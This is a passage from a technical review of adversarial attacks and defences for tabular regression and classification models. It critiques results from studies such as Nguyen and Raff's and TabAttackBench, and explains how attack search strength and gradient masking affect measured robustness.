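Their certified accuracy counts the predictions that are within 10° of the true angle and cannot move by more than 10° under attack. On 100 rotated images of handwritten digits, their best method reached 95% at a distance of 0.15, compared with 39% for α-smoothing. But a prediction that starts 10° off and moves another 10° ends up 20° off, so these figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy at a tolerance of 20°, not 10°. Using the same measure at a tolerance of 0.25 would overstate robust accuracy for the five houses. Every prediction needs a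 change of at least 0.264 to move by 0.25, so certified accuracy would be 80% at ρ = 0.1, although robust accuracy at τ = 0.25 is only 60%. For a valid lower bound at τ, the permitted movement for each row must be τ − |r|.

Zhang and Frank also ran PGD against their certificates. For 82 of the 100 images, the smallest successful change that PGD found was on average 3.4 times as long as the certified distance, and the true distance could lie anywhere between the two. For the other 18, the search reached its upper limit, so including them would have widened the average gap. For two images, PGD succeeded within the certified distance, which a valid certificate rules out. Zhang and Frank attribute this to estimation from a limited number of noisy samples, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee strict validity for finite samples.

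The upper and lower bounds also have to refer to the same model. Randomised smoothing certifies the combined prediction, not the original model's, so a tester who attacks the original model and certifies the smoothed one has not bracketed either model's robust accuracy. The certified distance also shrinks when the limit applies to each feature separately, because converting an L2 certificate into an L∞ one means dividing the distance by √d, where d is the number of features. The divisor is 2.8 for the eight features of the California housing data and 28 for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. Tables with few columns are therefore better suited to such certificates than images, although the Gaussian noise used in smoothing makes little sense for a column of categories or whole numbers.

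### Does the true value stay the same?

All the error-based measures compare the prediction for the altered row with the true value of the original one. Whether this is right depends on what the change represents. If the owner of house C overstates its floor area by 0.1, the house doesn't change. The prediction rises by 0.08, to 2.73, and the error grows from 0.15 to 0.23. If the owner instead builds an extension of the same size, the house becomes more valuable. If the market values floor area exactly as the model does, the true value also rises by 0.08, and the error stays at 0.15. The altered row is identical in both cases, so a tester cannot tell from the data which error is right.

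If a linear model has weights w and market prices are linear with weights v, a false report δ changes the residual by w·δ, while a real change δ changes it by (w − v)·δ. A test that holds the true value fixed therefore measures how strongly the model responds to a feature, not whether that response is correct. Such a test can overrate a model that ignores plot size, which is perfectly robust to false reports about plot size but will misjudge any house whose owner buys the neighbouring land.

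Even a perfect model has some error on this test. If a model's weights matched the market exactly and its clean error were zero, overstating the floor area by 0.1 would still cause an error of 0.08, because the model cannot detect that the reported area is false.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* takes this into account when choosing ε. The attacker falsifies the wind-speed forecast, which has no effect on the real wind. The budget corresponds to about 0.5 metres per second, which on a reference turbine's power curve should never change the output by more than 10% of its rated power. A physically accurate model could therefore show errors of up to roughly that size. The increase of 41 percentage points in the network for Germany is far larger, so most of it must come from faults in the network. The attack on a different network, which forecasts the output of single wind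 farms, raised the RMSE only from 12.90% to 15.30%, and a sensible response to the false wind speeds could explain that entire increase. Steering this network towards a chosen forecast took very large changes in wind speed, often similar in shape to that forecast, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model behaves correctly.

Even the smallest change to a categorical feature can change the correct answer. In a classification example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, an applicant's status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature changes, so the L0 size is 1, but a lender would be right to reject the altered application. Machiraju and Balasubramanian address the problem for images by requiring that people would give the same answer before and after the change. For example, a driver would steer the same way in light fog, so the true steering angle stays the same. The closest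 equivalent for house prices would be to ask an appraiser to value both versions of the row, which is slow and introduces the appraiser's own errors.

Robust accuracy can also be measured by letting the true value change with the altered input. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* describes a measure in which an adversary changes how often different inputs occur, while the relationship between inputs and true values stays the same. This suits real changes, such as many owners in a town building extensions, but not falsely reported inputs.

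If the tester can put an upper bound on how far the true value might move, robust accuracy becomes a range. Suppose no real change within the budget could alter a house's value by more than 0.05. Houses A and B, with errors under attack of 0.16 and 0.19, would stay within the tolerance of 0.25 even if the true value moved 0.05 away from the prediction. Houses D and E, at 0.34 and 0.45, would fail even if it moved 0.05 closer. House C, at 0.29, could pass or fail, so robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%.

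## What have these attacks done to tabular regression models in experiments?

Only a few experiments have tested FGSM or PGD on tabular regression models. They report average errors rather than the share of predictions that stay within a tolerance. The increases in mean squared error (MSE) range from 9% to 95-fold, and much of that spread reflects how accurate each model was before the attack.

### Six prediction tasks from 2018

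Nguyen and Raff trained neural networks on five public datasets, one of which has two targets. Each network has a single hidden layer with as many units as there are features. They trained each one six times from different random weights and averaged the results. FGSM used ε = 0.1 on normalised features, and PGD took ten steps within the same limit. Without any defence, the networks had these errors on test rows:

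| Target | Rows | Features | MSE, no attack | MSE, FGSM | MSE, PGD | Rise under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house values ($1,000s) | 506 | 13 | 14.7 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 3.3-fold |
| Murders per community in 1995 | 2,215 | 101 | 1,840 | 2,010 | 2,010 | 1.09-fold |
| Position of a CT scan slice | 53,500 | 384 | 94.1 | 516 | 522 | 5.5-fold |
| Malware risk score (0 to 1) | 107,856 | 482 | 0.067 | 0.278 | 0.322 | 4.1-fold |
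| Wear of a ship's compressor | 11,934 | 16 | 0.00034 | 0.0172 | 0.0173 | 51-fold |
| Wear of a ship's turbine | 11,934 | 16 | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.0132 | 95-fold |

On the Boston data, FGSM raised the root mean squared error from about $3,800 to $6,950, in 1970s prices. The mean squared error (MSE) gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, because the share of errors above a tolerance τ can't exceed MSE/τ². At least 85% of the Boston predictions were therefore within $10,000 of the true price before the attack, and at least 51% still were during it. The true shares could be much higher.

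The attacker could change every feature, including the zeros that make up about 89% of the entries in the malware table and 65% in the CT table. Many of these zeros mean that something did not happen or was not there, so some of the altered rows probably describe programs and scans that could not exist.

### Why the relative damage varies so much

A ratio of two errors depends both on how far the attack moves the predictions and on how wrong they already were. The reported averages are enough to separate these two effects roughly. Let s be the root mean square of the attack's shifts to the predictions. The RMSE can't rise by more than s, so s is at least the increase in RMSE. If the attack always pushes predictions away from the true value, the MSE rises by at least s², so s is at most the square root of the increase in MSE.

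This puts the typical shift between $3,100 and $5,800 for Boston and between 2 and 13 murders for the crime data. The undefended crime network had an RMSE of 43 murders before the attack, so even a shift of 13 adds little to the average error. The 9% rise is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Nguyen and Raff's defended network, described below, had a clean MSE of 252 on the same data, about a seventh of the undefended network's 1,840.

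The turbine coefficient in this simulated dataset only runs from 0.975 to 1. FGSM moved a typical prediction by between 0.103 and 0.114, about four times that range. Clipping each prediction to the range would cap the squared error at 0.025², or 0.000625, which is 4.5 times the clean MSE. Without clipping, the attack raised the MSE to 95 times its clean value.

The turbine network was also poor without an attack. The simulation covers the target's range evenly, so predicting the midpoint, 0.9875, for every row gives an MSE of about 0.000056. The network's clean MSE was 0.000139, more than twice as high. This comparison assumes that the target kept its original scale, as it probably did, because Nguyen and Raff mention normalising only the features. If so, the most dramatic figure in their study comes from a network that had not learned its task. A constant prediction would also have been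 impossible to attack, because it doesn't depend on the features.

The number of features doesn't explain why the damage varies across tasks. The naval tasks, with 16 features, had the largest relative damage, and the crime task, with 101, had the smallest.

Nguyen and Raff tested two other explanations. The first is that attacks do more damage on rows with larger true values. They found some evidence of this, but also exceptions, such as a spike in vulnerability among CT slices with a true value near 27. They measured damage as the distance from the attacked prediction to the true value, which includes any error from before the attack, so part of the trend could come from worse clean predictions for large values. The second explanation is that attacks succeed where training rows are sparse. They found no such relation, and on the naval data the most successful attacks were on rows in dense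 regions.

They conclude that the best remaining explanation is numerical instability, meaning that the network's output changes too much when its input changes slightly. This nearly restates the finding, because a network with steep slopes is vulnerable to FGSM almost by definition. The open question is why training produces steeper slopes on some tables than on others.

### A defence that allows some slope

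Nguyen and Raff's defence, Adversarial Numerical Stability Regularization (ANSR), adds a penalty to the training loss. It works as follows for each training row:

1. Find the nearest other training row, and note its distance and the difference between the two true values.
2. Draw 100 random points around the row, within a chosen multiple of that distance.
3. Compare the prediction at each point with the prediction for the row itself.
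4. Ignore the change in prediction if it is no larger than the difference between the true values. Otherwise, add its square to the penalty.

Training then minimises the usual squared error plus the average penalty times a weight λ. Suppose house C is worth 2.50 and its nearest neighbour is worth 2.60. A random point that moves the prediction by 0.08 adds no penalty, because the real prices of the two houses differ by 0.10. A point that moves it by 0.14 adds 0.14², or 0.0196.

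The exemption in step 4 lets predictions change with the inputs when they should. Earlier defences penalise every slope, which can make a house-price model's predictions respond too little to its inputs.

The random points are a potential weakness, since an attacker chooses the worst point, not an average one. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that the samples may miss the region where adversarial examples lie. But the penalty can still help. For a linear model without the exemption, the average squared change in the prediction under such noise is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so ANSR would act like ridge regression and shrink the slopes that FGSM uses.

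They compared ANSR with gradient regularisation, which penalises the slopes of the loss directly, and with the pseudo-Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squared error does. They also combined all three. Each cell in this table gives the MSE without an attack and then under PGD:

| Target | No defence | ANSR | Gradient regularisation | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 14.7 → 48.9 | 14.8 → 25.0 | 13.2 → 37.3 | 16.3 → 25.2 |
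| Murders | 1,840 → 2,010 | 252 → 287 | 1,760 → 1,910 | 315 → 348 |
| CT slices | 94.1 → 522 | 145 → 321 | 102 → 376 | 130 → 270 |
| Malware | 0.067 → 0.322 | 0.062 → 0.251 | 0.072 → 0.157 | 0.181 → 0.194 |
| Compressor | 0.00034 → 0.0173 | 0.00031 → 0.0118 | 0.00036 → 0.0142 | 0.00032 → 0.0122 |
| Turbine | 0.00014 → 0.0132 | 0.00016 → 0.0127 | 0.00015 → 0.0133 | 0.00020 → 0.0119 |

Among the individual defences, ANSR had the lowest error under PGD on five of the six tasks. Its clearest success was on Boston, where it halved the error under attack with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On the CT data, it cut the error under attack by 39% but raised the clean error by 54%. On the turbine task, its improvement of 0.0005 was far smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 0.0045.

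On the crime data, ANSR mainly made the network better at predicting murders. Its sevenfold reduction in error under attack looks the most impressive of the results, but it reduced the clean error sevenfold too. The attack raised the defended network's MSE by 14% and the undefended network's by 9%, so a ranking by percentage increase would put the undefended network first, although its predictions were far worse with or without an attack. The pseudo-Huber loss achieved most of the same gain, with an MSE of 295 on clean data and 354 under PGD, which suggests that a few communities with very many murders had distorted the ordinary training.

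Gradient regularisation did best on malware, with an MSE of 0.157 under PGD, but the same networks had an MSE of 0.169 under FGSM. Ten steps of PGD should do at least as much damage as one step of FGSM with the same limit, so PGD evidently did not find the most damaging changes, and 0.157 understates the worst-case error. The attack barely changed the combined defence's error on malware, but its clean error was nearly three times that of the undefended network. A network whose predictions barely depend on its inputs would give a similar result.

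The comparison favours the defended networks in one respect. Nguyen and Raff chose each defence's settings to minimise the error under PGD, so the defender knew the attack and its budget in advance. The undefended network had no such settings to tune. For gradient regularisation on malware, they chose a strength of 2.9, although the theoretically recommended value is ε, or 0.1.

### Attacking a chosen set of columns

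Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, derive a white-box attack from the network's Jacobian J, a matrix with one row of slopes for each output. With a single output, the Jacobian is the gradient. A small change δ to the inputs shifts the outputs by approximately Jδ. If the L2 norm of δ is limited, the most damaging δ for this approximation points in the direction that J stretches most, which standard linear algebra can find in one calculation. The attack suits industrial models that predict several quantities at once.

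In tests on public and industrial tables, the attack did more damage than random perturbations, which are a weak baseline. More usefully, it can target a chosen subset of the inputs. In the house-price model with ε = 0.1, falsifying only the floor area can move the prediction by 0.08, and falsifying only age and plot size can move it by 0.06. An engineer can use the same calculation to find which sensors a model depends on most.

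Kong and Ge (2023) also developed attacks for regression in *Adversarial Attacks on Regression Systems via Gradient Optimization*. They proposed two algorithms, according to *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe Kong and Ge's work as an adaptation of iterative FGSM.

### Four newer benchmarks

*Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* compares six ways of training a network to discard information about its inputs that it doesn't need for the prediction. This is meant to make the output less sensitive to small changes in the inputs. The paper proves a related guarantee, but it assumes that the features are Gaussian and uncorrelated, with equal variances, which is rarely true of real tables.

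The tests use data on California house values, household energy use, Beijing air pollution and bicycle rentals. The networks have either three fully connected layers or an LSTM (a design for sequences) before the final predictor. The table shows the RMSE of the paper's own method and, in brackets, the lowest RMSE among five rival methods. The clean figures cover two settings, one without compression and one where the network discards half of the measured information.

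| Dataset | Clean RMSE, own method | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.245 to 0.251 | 0.635 (0.641) | 0.755 (0.732) |
| Energy use | 0.056 to 0.058 | 0.290 (0.385) | 0.402 (0.463) |
| Air pollution | 0.022 to 0.027 | 0.278 (0.311) | 0.324 (0.349) |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.404 to 0.412 | 1.478 (1.487) | 1.786 (1.840) |

FGSM multiplied the RMSE by about 2.5 on the housing data and by at least ten on the air-pollution data. As in the naval tasks, the model with the smallest error before the attack had the largest proportional increase. Squaring these factors gives the increase in MSE, which can be compared with Nguyen and Raff's results. For the housing data, it was about 6.5-fold.

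The paper states that its method outperforms the others under both FGSM and PGD, but its results show that a rival method, nonlinear information bottleneck, had a lower error on housing under PGD. The method's advantage under FGSM is about 1% on housing and on bicycle rentals, and the table of attack results doesn't show how much the errors varied between training runs. The evidence for the method is stronger on energy use, where its error under FGSM was 25% lower than the best rival's.

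PGD had three times FGSM's budget, so the two attack columns don't directly compare the methods. Given that budget, the increase in error is surprisingly small. If the housing network were linear, FGSM's result at ε = 0.1 would imply a shift of at least 0.38, and three times the budget would give an RMSE of at least 1.15. PGD reached only 0.755, and it fell similarly short on the other three tables. Either the networks' outputs change more slowly as the inputs move further from the original row, or PGD missed the most damaging changes. It took only five steps of 0.1, and the networks add random noise to their internal values, which can make gradients less reliable. Running FGSM at ε = 0.3 would have been a quick way to check.

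### Training a second network to attack

Attackers can also train a network to produce the changes. Haldar and Song (2023) did this in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, with the Boston data and the diabetes data that Ribeiro and colleagues used. One network, with hidden layers of 50 and 20 units, predicts the target, and a second network outputs a change to each row within an L2 limit. Each of the 400 rounds trains the predictor to reduce the error under attack, then trains the attacking network to increase it. Once trained, the attacking network can alter new rows without computing the predictor's gradient.

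Haldar and Song compared this pair with a predictor trained against PGD, which took 50 steps and kept the best of ten starting points. They plot how the error under FGSM, PGD and the learned attack changes during training, and report that the learned attack was stronger than PGD at larger limits. Both attacks had the same limit, so PGD can't have found the worst change in those cases. One possible reason is its step size of 0.01. If each step has that length, 50 steps can't move the input further than 0.5.

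The learned attack's success is more surprising because its network for regression receives only the features, whereas the theory assumes that the attacker sees the true value. Without that value, the network cannot compute whether the prediction is too high or too low, so it may push the prediction in the wrong direction. For house C, this mistake under the L∞ limit used earlier would lower the prediction from 2.65 to 2.51 and reduce the error from 0.15 to 0.01.

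Both predictors had been trained to resist attacks, and the experiment didn't include an ordinary network. It therefore helps compare the attacks and the training methods, but it doesn't measure how much damage these attacks do to a typical model of house prices or disease progression.

### FGSM on simulated 5G data

*Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* describes the newest of these experiments, which concerns path loss, the weakening of a radio signal between a base station and a user. The researchers simulated a 28 GHz network in central Boston and obtained 105,842 rows. The features include each user's position and the signal's angles of arrival, power in watts and arrival time in seconds. They fitted a linear regression, then copied its weights into a one-layer neural network so that standard software could compute the gradients.

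FGSM raised the MSE by 33%, from 38.51 to 51.40, and lowered R² by 10%, from 0.80 to 0.72. The RMSE rose from 6.2 to 7.2 decibels. This one-decibel increase is modest, but the size of the attack is hard to interpret.

This was probably an evasion attack, which alters the inputs to a model that has already been trained. The researchers call it "poisoning source data for training", which suggests that they altered the training rows, but they describe no retraining after the attack. They split the data into 40% for training, 40% for the attack and 20% for testing. They also restored the original error by removing the altered rows that a detector had found. Removing rows at prediction time could not have done this if poisoned rows had changed the model's weights.

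*Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) studies poisoning attacks on regression, in which the attacker adds rows to the training data. Unlike FGSM, which changes only features, these attacks optimise both the features and the target values of the added rows, because a false target can shift the fitted line as effectively as a false feature.

The attack budget, ε, is a bigger problem. The study gives it as 1⁻¹⁰, which equals 1 but presumably means 10⁻¹⁰, and gives no scaling for the features. The reported errors imply that the predictions shifted by 1.0 to 3.6 decibels. This shift equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so if ε is 10⁻¹⁰, that sum would have to be at least ten billion.

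That is possible if one column contains extremely small numbers, probably received power in watts. A path loss of 100 decibels leaves one ten-billionth of the transmitted power, so if the base station transmits one watt, the user receives 10⁻¹⁰ watts. A change of 10⁻¹⁰ could double that value or reduce it to zero, but it would be negligible for a distance in metres. Such a small budget may therefore have allowed the attack to overwrite one column while leaving the others almost unchanged.

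The direction of the attack is also unclear. The researchers say they wanted to maximise the predicted path loss and refer to "maximizing the sign of the gradient", which may mean they raised every prediction, even those already too low. In that case, the shift was probably about 3.6 decibels, since the errors of a least-squares model roughly cancel on average. Many underestimates would also have moved closer to the truth.

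The study's printed formula omits the original row, but the code must have added the change to that row. Otherwise, nearly every feature would have been close to zero and the predictions almost constant, which is incompatible with an R² of 0.72.

The researchers also trained tree-based classifiers to recognise attacked rows. The best, LightGBM, had precision and recall of about 98%. After they removed the rows it flagged, the regression had an MSE of 37.55 on the remaining 5,029 rows. Removing rows keeps the average error down but leaves the flagged users without a prediction. The high detection rate fits the explanation above, because a classifier could easily spot power readings that had doubled or turned negative. LightGBM was trained on examples of this attack, so the result doesn't show that it would recognise a different one.

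### Tabular foundation models and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Recent robustness work on tabular foundation models such as TabPFN still concentrates on classification. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) attacks these models at prediction time with a version of PGD constrained by each table's rules and with a gradient-free search method. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. Under the most damaging of its eight manipulations, TabPFN's average score fell from 0.854 to 0.756 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.737. TabPFN can also predict numbers, but testing its robustness in regression would need a regression table, a stated tolerance and an attack on the predicted value.

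Some newer work tampers with regression models in other ways. *Unlearning Attacks for Regression Learning* describes an attack that exploits machine unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of selected training rows. The attack picks influential rows, usually those far from the fitted plane, and makes the model unlearn them. On five public datasets, unlearning 0.5% of the data changed predictions for the targeted rows by more than 35%. This is not an evasion attack, because it doesn't change the row given to the model at prediction time.

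None of these regression experiments uses the Carlini-Wagner attack. *TabAttackBench* (2025) tests it on tabular classifiers, alongside FGSM and PGD. The closest regression test is still the one by Meng and colleagues on EEG recordings.

If a network is nearly linear within the budget, FGSM results can be used to estimate roughly how large a change is needed to move a prediction by a given amount. On the Boston data, PGD did only about 1% more damage than FGSM, which suggests that Nguyen and Raff's network was nearly linear there. The network's predictions typically shifted by $3,100 to $5,800 at ε = 0.1, which implies that an ε of about 0.02 to 0.03 would move a typical prediction by $1,000. This estimate assumes that the attacker can change all 13 features. Finding the smallest L2 change, or the smallest number of features an attacker would have to falsify, would require a separate experiment.

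## How far do the results depend on the strength of the attack?

An attack can be stronger because its budget allows larger changes, or because it finds more damaging changes within the same budget. Both lower the reported robust accuracy. A larger budget makes the test harder for the model, while a better search brings the measured result closer to the true worst case. Most of the evidence on either effect in tabular data comes from classifiers.

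### Robust accuracy as the budget grows

The table shows robust accuracy for the five houses, at a tolerance of 0.25, as ε grows. The weak attack moves each prediction half as far as the worst permitted change would.

| Budget ε | Robust accuracy, full search | Robust accuracy, weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.15 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 40% |
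| 0.30 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% |

The house-price model is linear, so halving the budget halves the shift. The weak attack, which produces half the shift of the full search, therefore gives the same result at ε = 0.2 as the full search does at ε = 0.1. Someone who saw only the weak attack's curve would think the model tolerates changes twice as large as it does, and could not detect the error from the curve.

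True robust accuracy can't rise as ε grows, because every change allowed at a budget of 0.1 is also allowed at 0.2. If a measured curve rises, the search must have missed a successful change at the larger budget. A tester can correct the curve by saving each altered row that succeeds and counting it as a success at all larger budgets.

### Steps, step size and restarts

PGD must be able to reach the edge of the allowed region. From a random start, a feature may need to travel up to 2ε, so the number of steps times the step size should be at least 2ε. With ten steps of ε/10, a feature can travel only ε. On a linear model, a feature that starts on the wrong side of its original value then stops short of the limit, and the average change across random starts is 75% of ε. For house C at ε = 0.1, PGD with these settings would be weaker than FGSM, raising the prediction by 0.105 on average instead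 of 0.14.

Larger steps cover the distance but can jump past a peak in the error. With more steps, each one can be small and the attack can still cover the region, but each step requires computing a gradient.

Restarts help when the error has several peaks. If 5% of starting points lead to the highest peak, the chance of finding it is 40% with ten starts and 92% with 50. A tester with a fixed number of gradients must divide them between longer runs and more starts, and the better choice depends on the model. The tester can find out by doubling each in turn at a fixed ε. If the error still rises, the search was too weak. If it doesn't, the result is more credible, though the error can also level off because the search keeps getting stuck in the same places.

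PGD works the same with squared or absolute error when a regression model has one output, so the main choice is whether to push the prediction up or down. When the model has several outputs, the loss also determines which of them the attack changes most.

The Carlini-Wagner attack has two settings for search effort: the number of optimisation steps for each value of c, and the number of values of c. Trying more values can't make up for too few steps, because every value will fail if each run starts from the original row and ends before it can reach a wrong output.

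### Five attacks on eleven classification tables

*TabAttackBench* compares FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, with Gaussian noise as a baseline. DeepFool, another attack that looks for a small L2 change, repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. The benchmark covers 11 classification datasets with 569 to 1,000,000 rows and 5 to 105 features after encoding. The four models are logistic regression, a neural network with two hidden layers, and two transformers for tables, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer.

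The perturbation budgets (ε) range from 0.01 to 1 on min-max scaled features, with ε = 0 as the baseline. These are large by the standards of image attacks. FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD most often stopped improving at a budget of 0.3, or 30% of a column's range. On the California housing data, this would allow an attack to add up to 42 rooms per household.

The benchmark's attack success rate averages over all test rows, including rows the model already misclassified. It therefore equals 1 minus robust accuracy, and an attack that does nothing still gets a positive score. Logistic regression classified 63.7% of the Higgs particle-physics data correctly, so the lowest possible success rate there is 36.3%. A reported rate of 50% would mean the attack had changed only 21% of the correct predictions. On the breast cancer data, FT-Transformer's clean accuracy was 97.4%, so an attack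 that does nothing would score 2.6%.

FGSM often did about as well as the basic iterative method and PGD. The three had nearly identical success curves on the Higgs, house_16H, phoneme and MiniBooNE datasets. One explanation is that the models were nearly linear within the budget. But the benchmark ran PGD with ten steps of ε/10, which makes it weaker than FGSM on a linear model, so the similar curves are limited evidence that a stronger attack would have done no better.

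Logistic regression was the easiest model to attack on the numerical datasets, and the success rate against it often jumped at a particular ε. The model's linearity can explain both the jump and where it occurs. FGSM moves every row's score towards the boundary by the same amount, ε‖w‖₁, unless clipping limits the change. If many rows have similar scores, they cross the boundary at nearly the same ε.

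### Why Carlini-Wagner barely beat random noise

Carlini-Wagner gave the least consistent results in *TabAttackBench*. Its success rate approached 100% on the electricity data, but on some other combinations of dataset and model it barely outperformed Gaussian noise. *TabAttackBench* concludes that the attack is unreliable for general use on tabular data.

A more likely explanation is that the Carlini-Wagner attack searched poorly. It has no limit on the size of its changes, so it should succeed on every row where FGSM succeeds at any budget, provided both attacks keep the features within the same range. When it does worse than FGSM, it must have missed changes that would have worked. The choice of L2 doesn't explain the failures, because DeepFool also minimises L2 size and reached high success rates.

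According to the preprint of *TabAttackBench*, the Carlini-Wagner attack ran for ten optimisation steps at each value of c, with a learning rate of 0.1, whereas Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 steps. The benchmark tried ten values of c, starting at 0.001, which is close to the original search. If the code multiplied c by ten after each failure, c could reach 1,000,000, which should be more than enough, but if it only doubled c, the last value would be 0.512, which could be too small.

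Ten steps are probably too few whatever the value of c. Adam usually changes each variable by no more than about the learning rate per step, so ten steps move ω by about 1 at most. If the code uses the tanh formula from the original attack, this limits how far each feature can move:

| Feature's scaled starting value | Highest value after ten steps | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
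| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

Many features are close to 0 or 1 before the attack, because min-max scaling squeezes together the typical values in any column with a few extreme entries and turns yes-or-no columns into 0s and 1s.

The results for logistic regression fit this explanation. On phoneme and jm1, a software-defect dataset, Carlini-Wagner changed 0% of the features, so it returned the original rows. FGSM's success on the same two models levelled off only at ε = 0.5, which suggests that many rows were too far from the boundary for Carlini-Wagner to reach it in ten short steps.

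Repeating the attack with 1,000 and 10,000 steps would show whether the number of steps was the problem. If the success rate stayed low after 10,000 steps on rows that FGSM could change, the cause would be something else, such as the tanh formula or the search for c. Logistic regression allows a check that takes even less compute, because a formula gives the exact L2 distance from each row to the boundary. A tester could compare this distance with the attack's result wherever the closest point on the boundary lies within the valid range.

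### When a failed attack looks subtle

*TabAttackBench* also measures how noticeable the changes are. On the numerical datasets, FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD changed between 80% and 100% of the features. DeepFool changed between 17% and 80%, and Carlini-Wagner between 0% and about 75% on most datasets. On the breast cancer data, all the attacks changed more than 80% of the features.

The L2 distances show a similar divide. On the Adult census data, Carlini-Wagner's average distance was between 0.00 and 0.13, and DeepFool's between 0.30 and 0.41. The L∞ attacks typically produced distances between 0.64 and 1.96, with a maximum of 4.42 for PGD. This is partly because the attacks minimise different things, but failures also lower Carlini-Wagner's average, because a search that finds nothing and returns the original row counts as a distance of zero. An average distance of zero on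 phoneme means that the attack changed nothing, but the preprint of *TabAttackBench* treats it as evidence that the attack finds minimal changes well. A fair comparison would average only over rows on which every attack succeeded.

Some of the distances are also too large for the stated budget of ε = 0.3 for the L∞ attacks in these comparisons. With 105 features, that budget allows an L2 distance of at most 0.3 × √105, or 3.07, so PGD can't have reached 4.42. The 3.14 reported for PGD on the COMPAS criminal-justice data is also impossible, since its 58 features allow at most 2.28. The distances appear to come from budgets chosen separately for each model, dataset and attack, some as large as 1. On house_16H, the L∞ attacks moved rows about three times as far for logistic regression and TabTransformer as for the other two models, and the budgets chosen for those two models were also three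 times as large, at 0.3 compared with 0.1.

The L2 attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, also do better on the preprint's outlier rates, which are based on the Mahalanobis distance. This distance accounts for each feature's spread and the correlations between features, so a house with many rooms but few bedrooms can be an outlier even if neither number is unusual by itself. On Adult, almost 100% of the rows altered by the L∞ attacks were outliers, compared with 14% to 34% for Carlini-Wagner and 20% to 46% for DeepFool. On COMPAS, the rates were 100% for the L∞ attacks, 6% to 9% for Carlini-Wagner, and 22% to 51% for DeepFool. The breast cancer data were an exception, because even the two L2 attacks had rates of 67% to 93%. These rates again make a failed attack look good, since a row it leaves unchanged is no more of an outlier than before.

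*TabAttackBench* scores attacks by the harmonic mean of four measures: the share of features changed, the L2 distance, the outlier rate, and the size of the changes relative to each feature's standard deviation. Lower values are better on all four. Because a harmonic mean stays close to its smallest input, one good result can outweigh three bad ones. An attack with the worst value of 1 on three measures and 0.01 on the fourth would look almost imperceptible, with a score of 0.04.

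Categorical features are another problem for the search. The benchmark represents each category as a separate column of zeros and ones, which gives Adult 99 categorical columns and 6 numerical ones. FGSM changed almost none of the categorical columns when attacking the neural networks. Since FGSM moves every feature with a nonzero gradient, except where clipping undoes the step, the networks' gradients for the unchanged columns were probably zero.

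PGD changed about 50% of the categorical columns, which *TabAttackBench* attributes to the projection step. The random start is a simpler explanation. It moves each zero up or down with equal probability, and clipping returns the negative values to zero, so about half the columns would change even if the gradient had no effect. Logistic regression did have usable gradients for these columns, so the attacks could use more of each row, which may partly explain its greater vulnerability on Adult.

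### Gradient masking and how to detect it

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are zero, noisy or misleading, so gradient attacks fail even though small, damaging changes to the input exist. It can be a side effect of a defence or of ordinary design choices. Suppose the house-price model rounds its output to the nearest $1,000. Its gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and FGSM returns the original row. At ε = 0.1, a tester would measure a robust accuracy of 80% for the five houses. The true figure is still 40%, because the rounding doesn't change any prediction in the earlier example.

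Several checks can expose such failures:

- Many steps should do at least as much damage as one step with the same budget.
- A larger budget should never make the model look more robust.
- A very large budget should break any model whose predictions depend on its inputs.
- Random noise, or changes computed on another model, shouldn't succeed where an attack on the model itself fails.

Failing a check shows that the search is inadequate, but not that the model is weak at the original budget. Nguyen and Raff's networks with gradient regularisation, for example, fail the check on steps for the malware data. Even if a model passes every check, the search may not have found the worst case.

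Some results in the preprint of *TabAttackBench* clearly violate the checks on budget. Against FT-Transformer, the basic iterative method became less successful at large ε on five datasets. At the highest budget, its success rate fell from about 35% to nearly 0% on the breast cancer data and from 100% to about 40% on MiniBooNE.

These drops can't reflect real robustness. All features lie between 0 and 1, so at ε = 1 the attacker can turn any row into any other. If the model assigns at least one row to each class, a successful change exists for every row, and the true success rate is 100%. The benchmark suggests that the steps were too large, or that the altered rows crossed the decision boundary more than once and returned to the correct side, either of which would be a failure of the search.

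A follow-up experiment in the benchmark used a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.2 and 20 steps instead of 10, and the success rate stayed high at large budgets. The benchmark calls 0.2 the default step size, but its description of the settings gives ε/10, which is 0.1 at the largest budget. Because the follow-up changed both settings at once, it doesn't show which one mattered more.

The same reasoning gives a simple check for regression models. With ε = 1 on min-max scaled features, an attacker can reach any prediction that the model makes for any row in the table. The predictions for the five houses range from 1.82 to 3.41. House C is worth 2.50, so a full-range attack should produce an error of at least 3.41 − 2.50 = 0.91. If PGD finds a smaller error, its search has failed. The check also works at smaller budgets, because the attacker can still change a row into any other row whose features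 all lie within ε of it, but most rows may have no neighbour that close. The check doesn't need a gradient, so it works for tree-based models too.

### The apparent robustness of TabPFN

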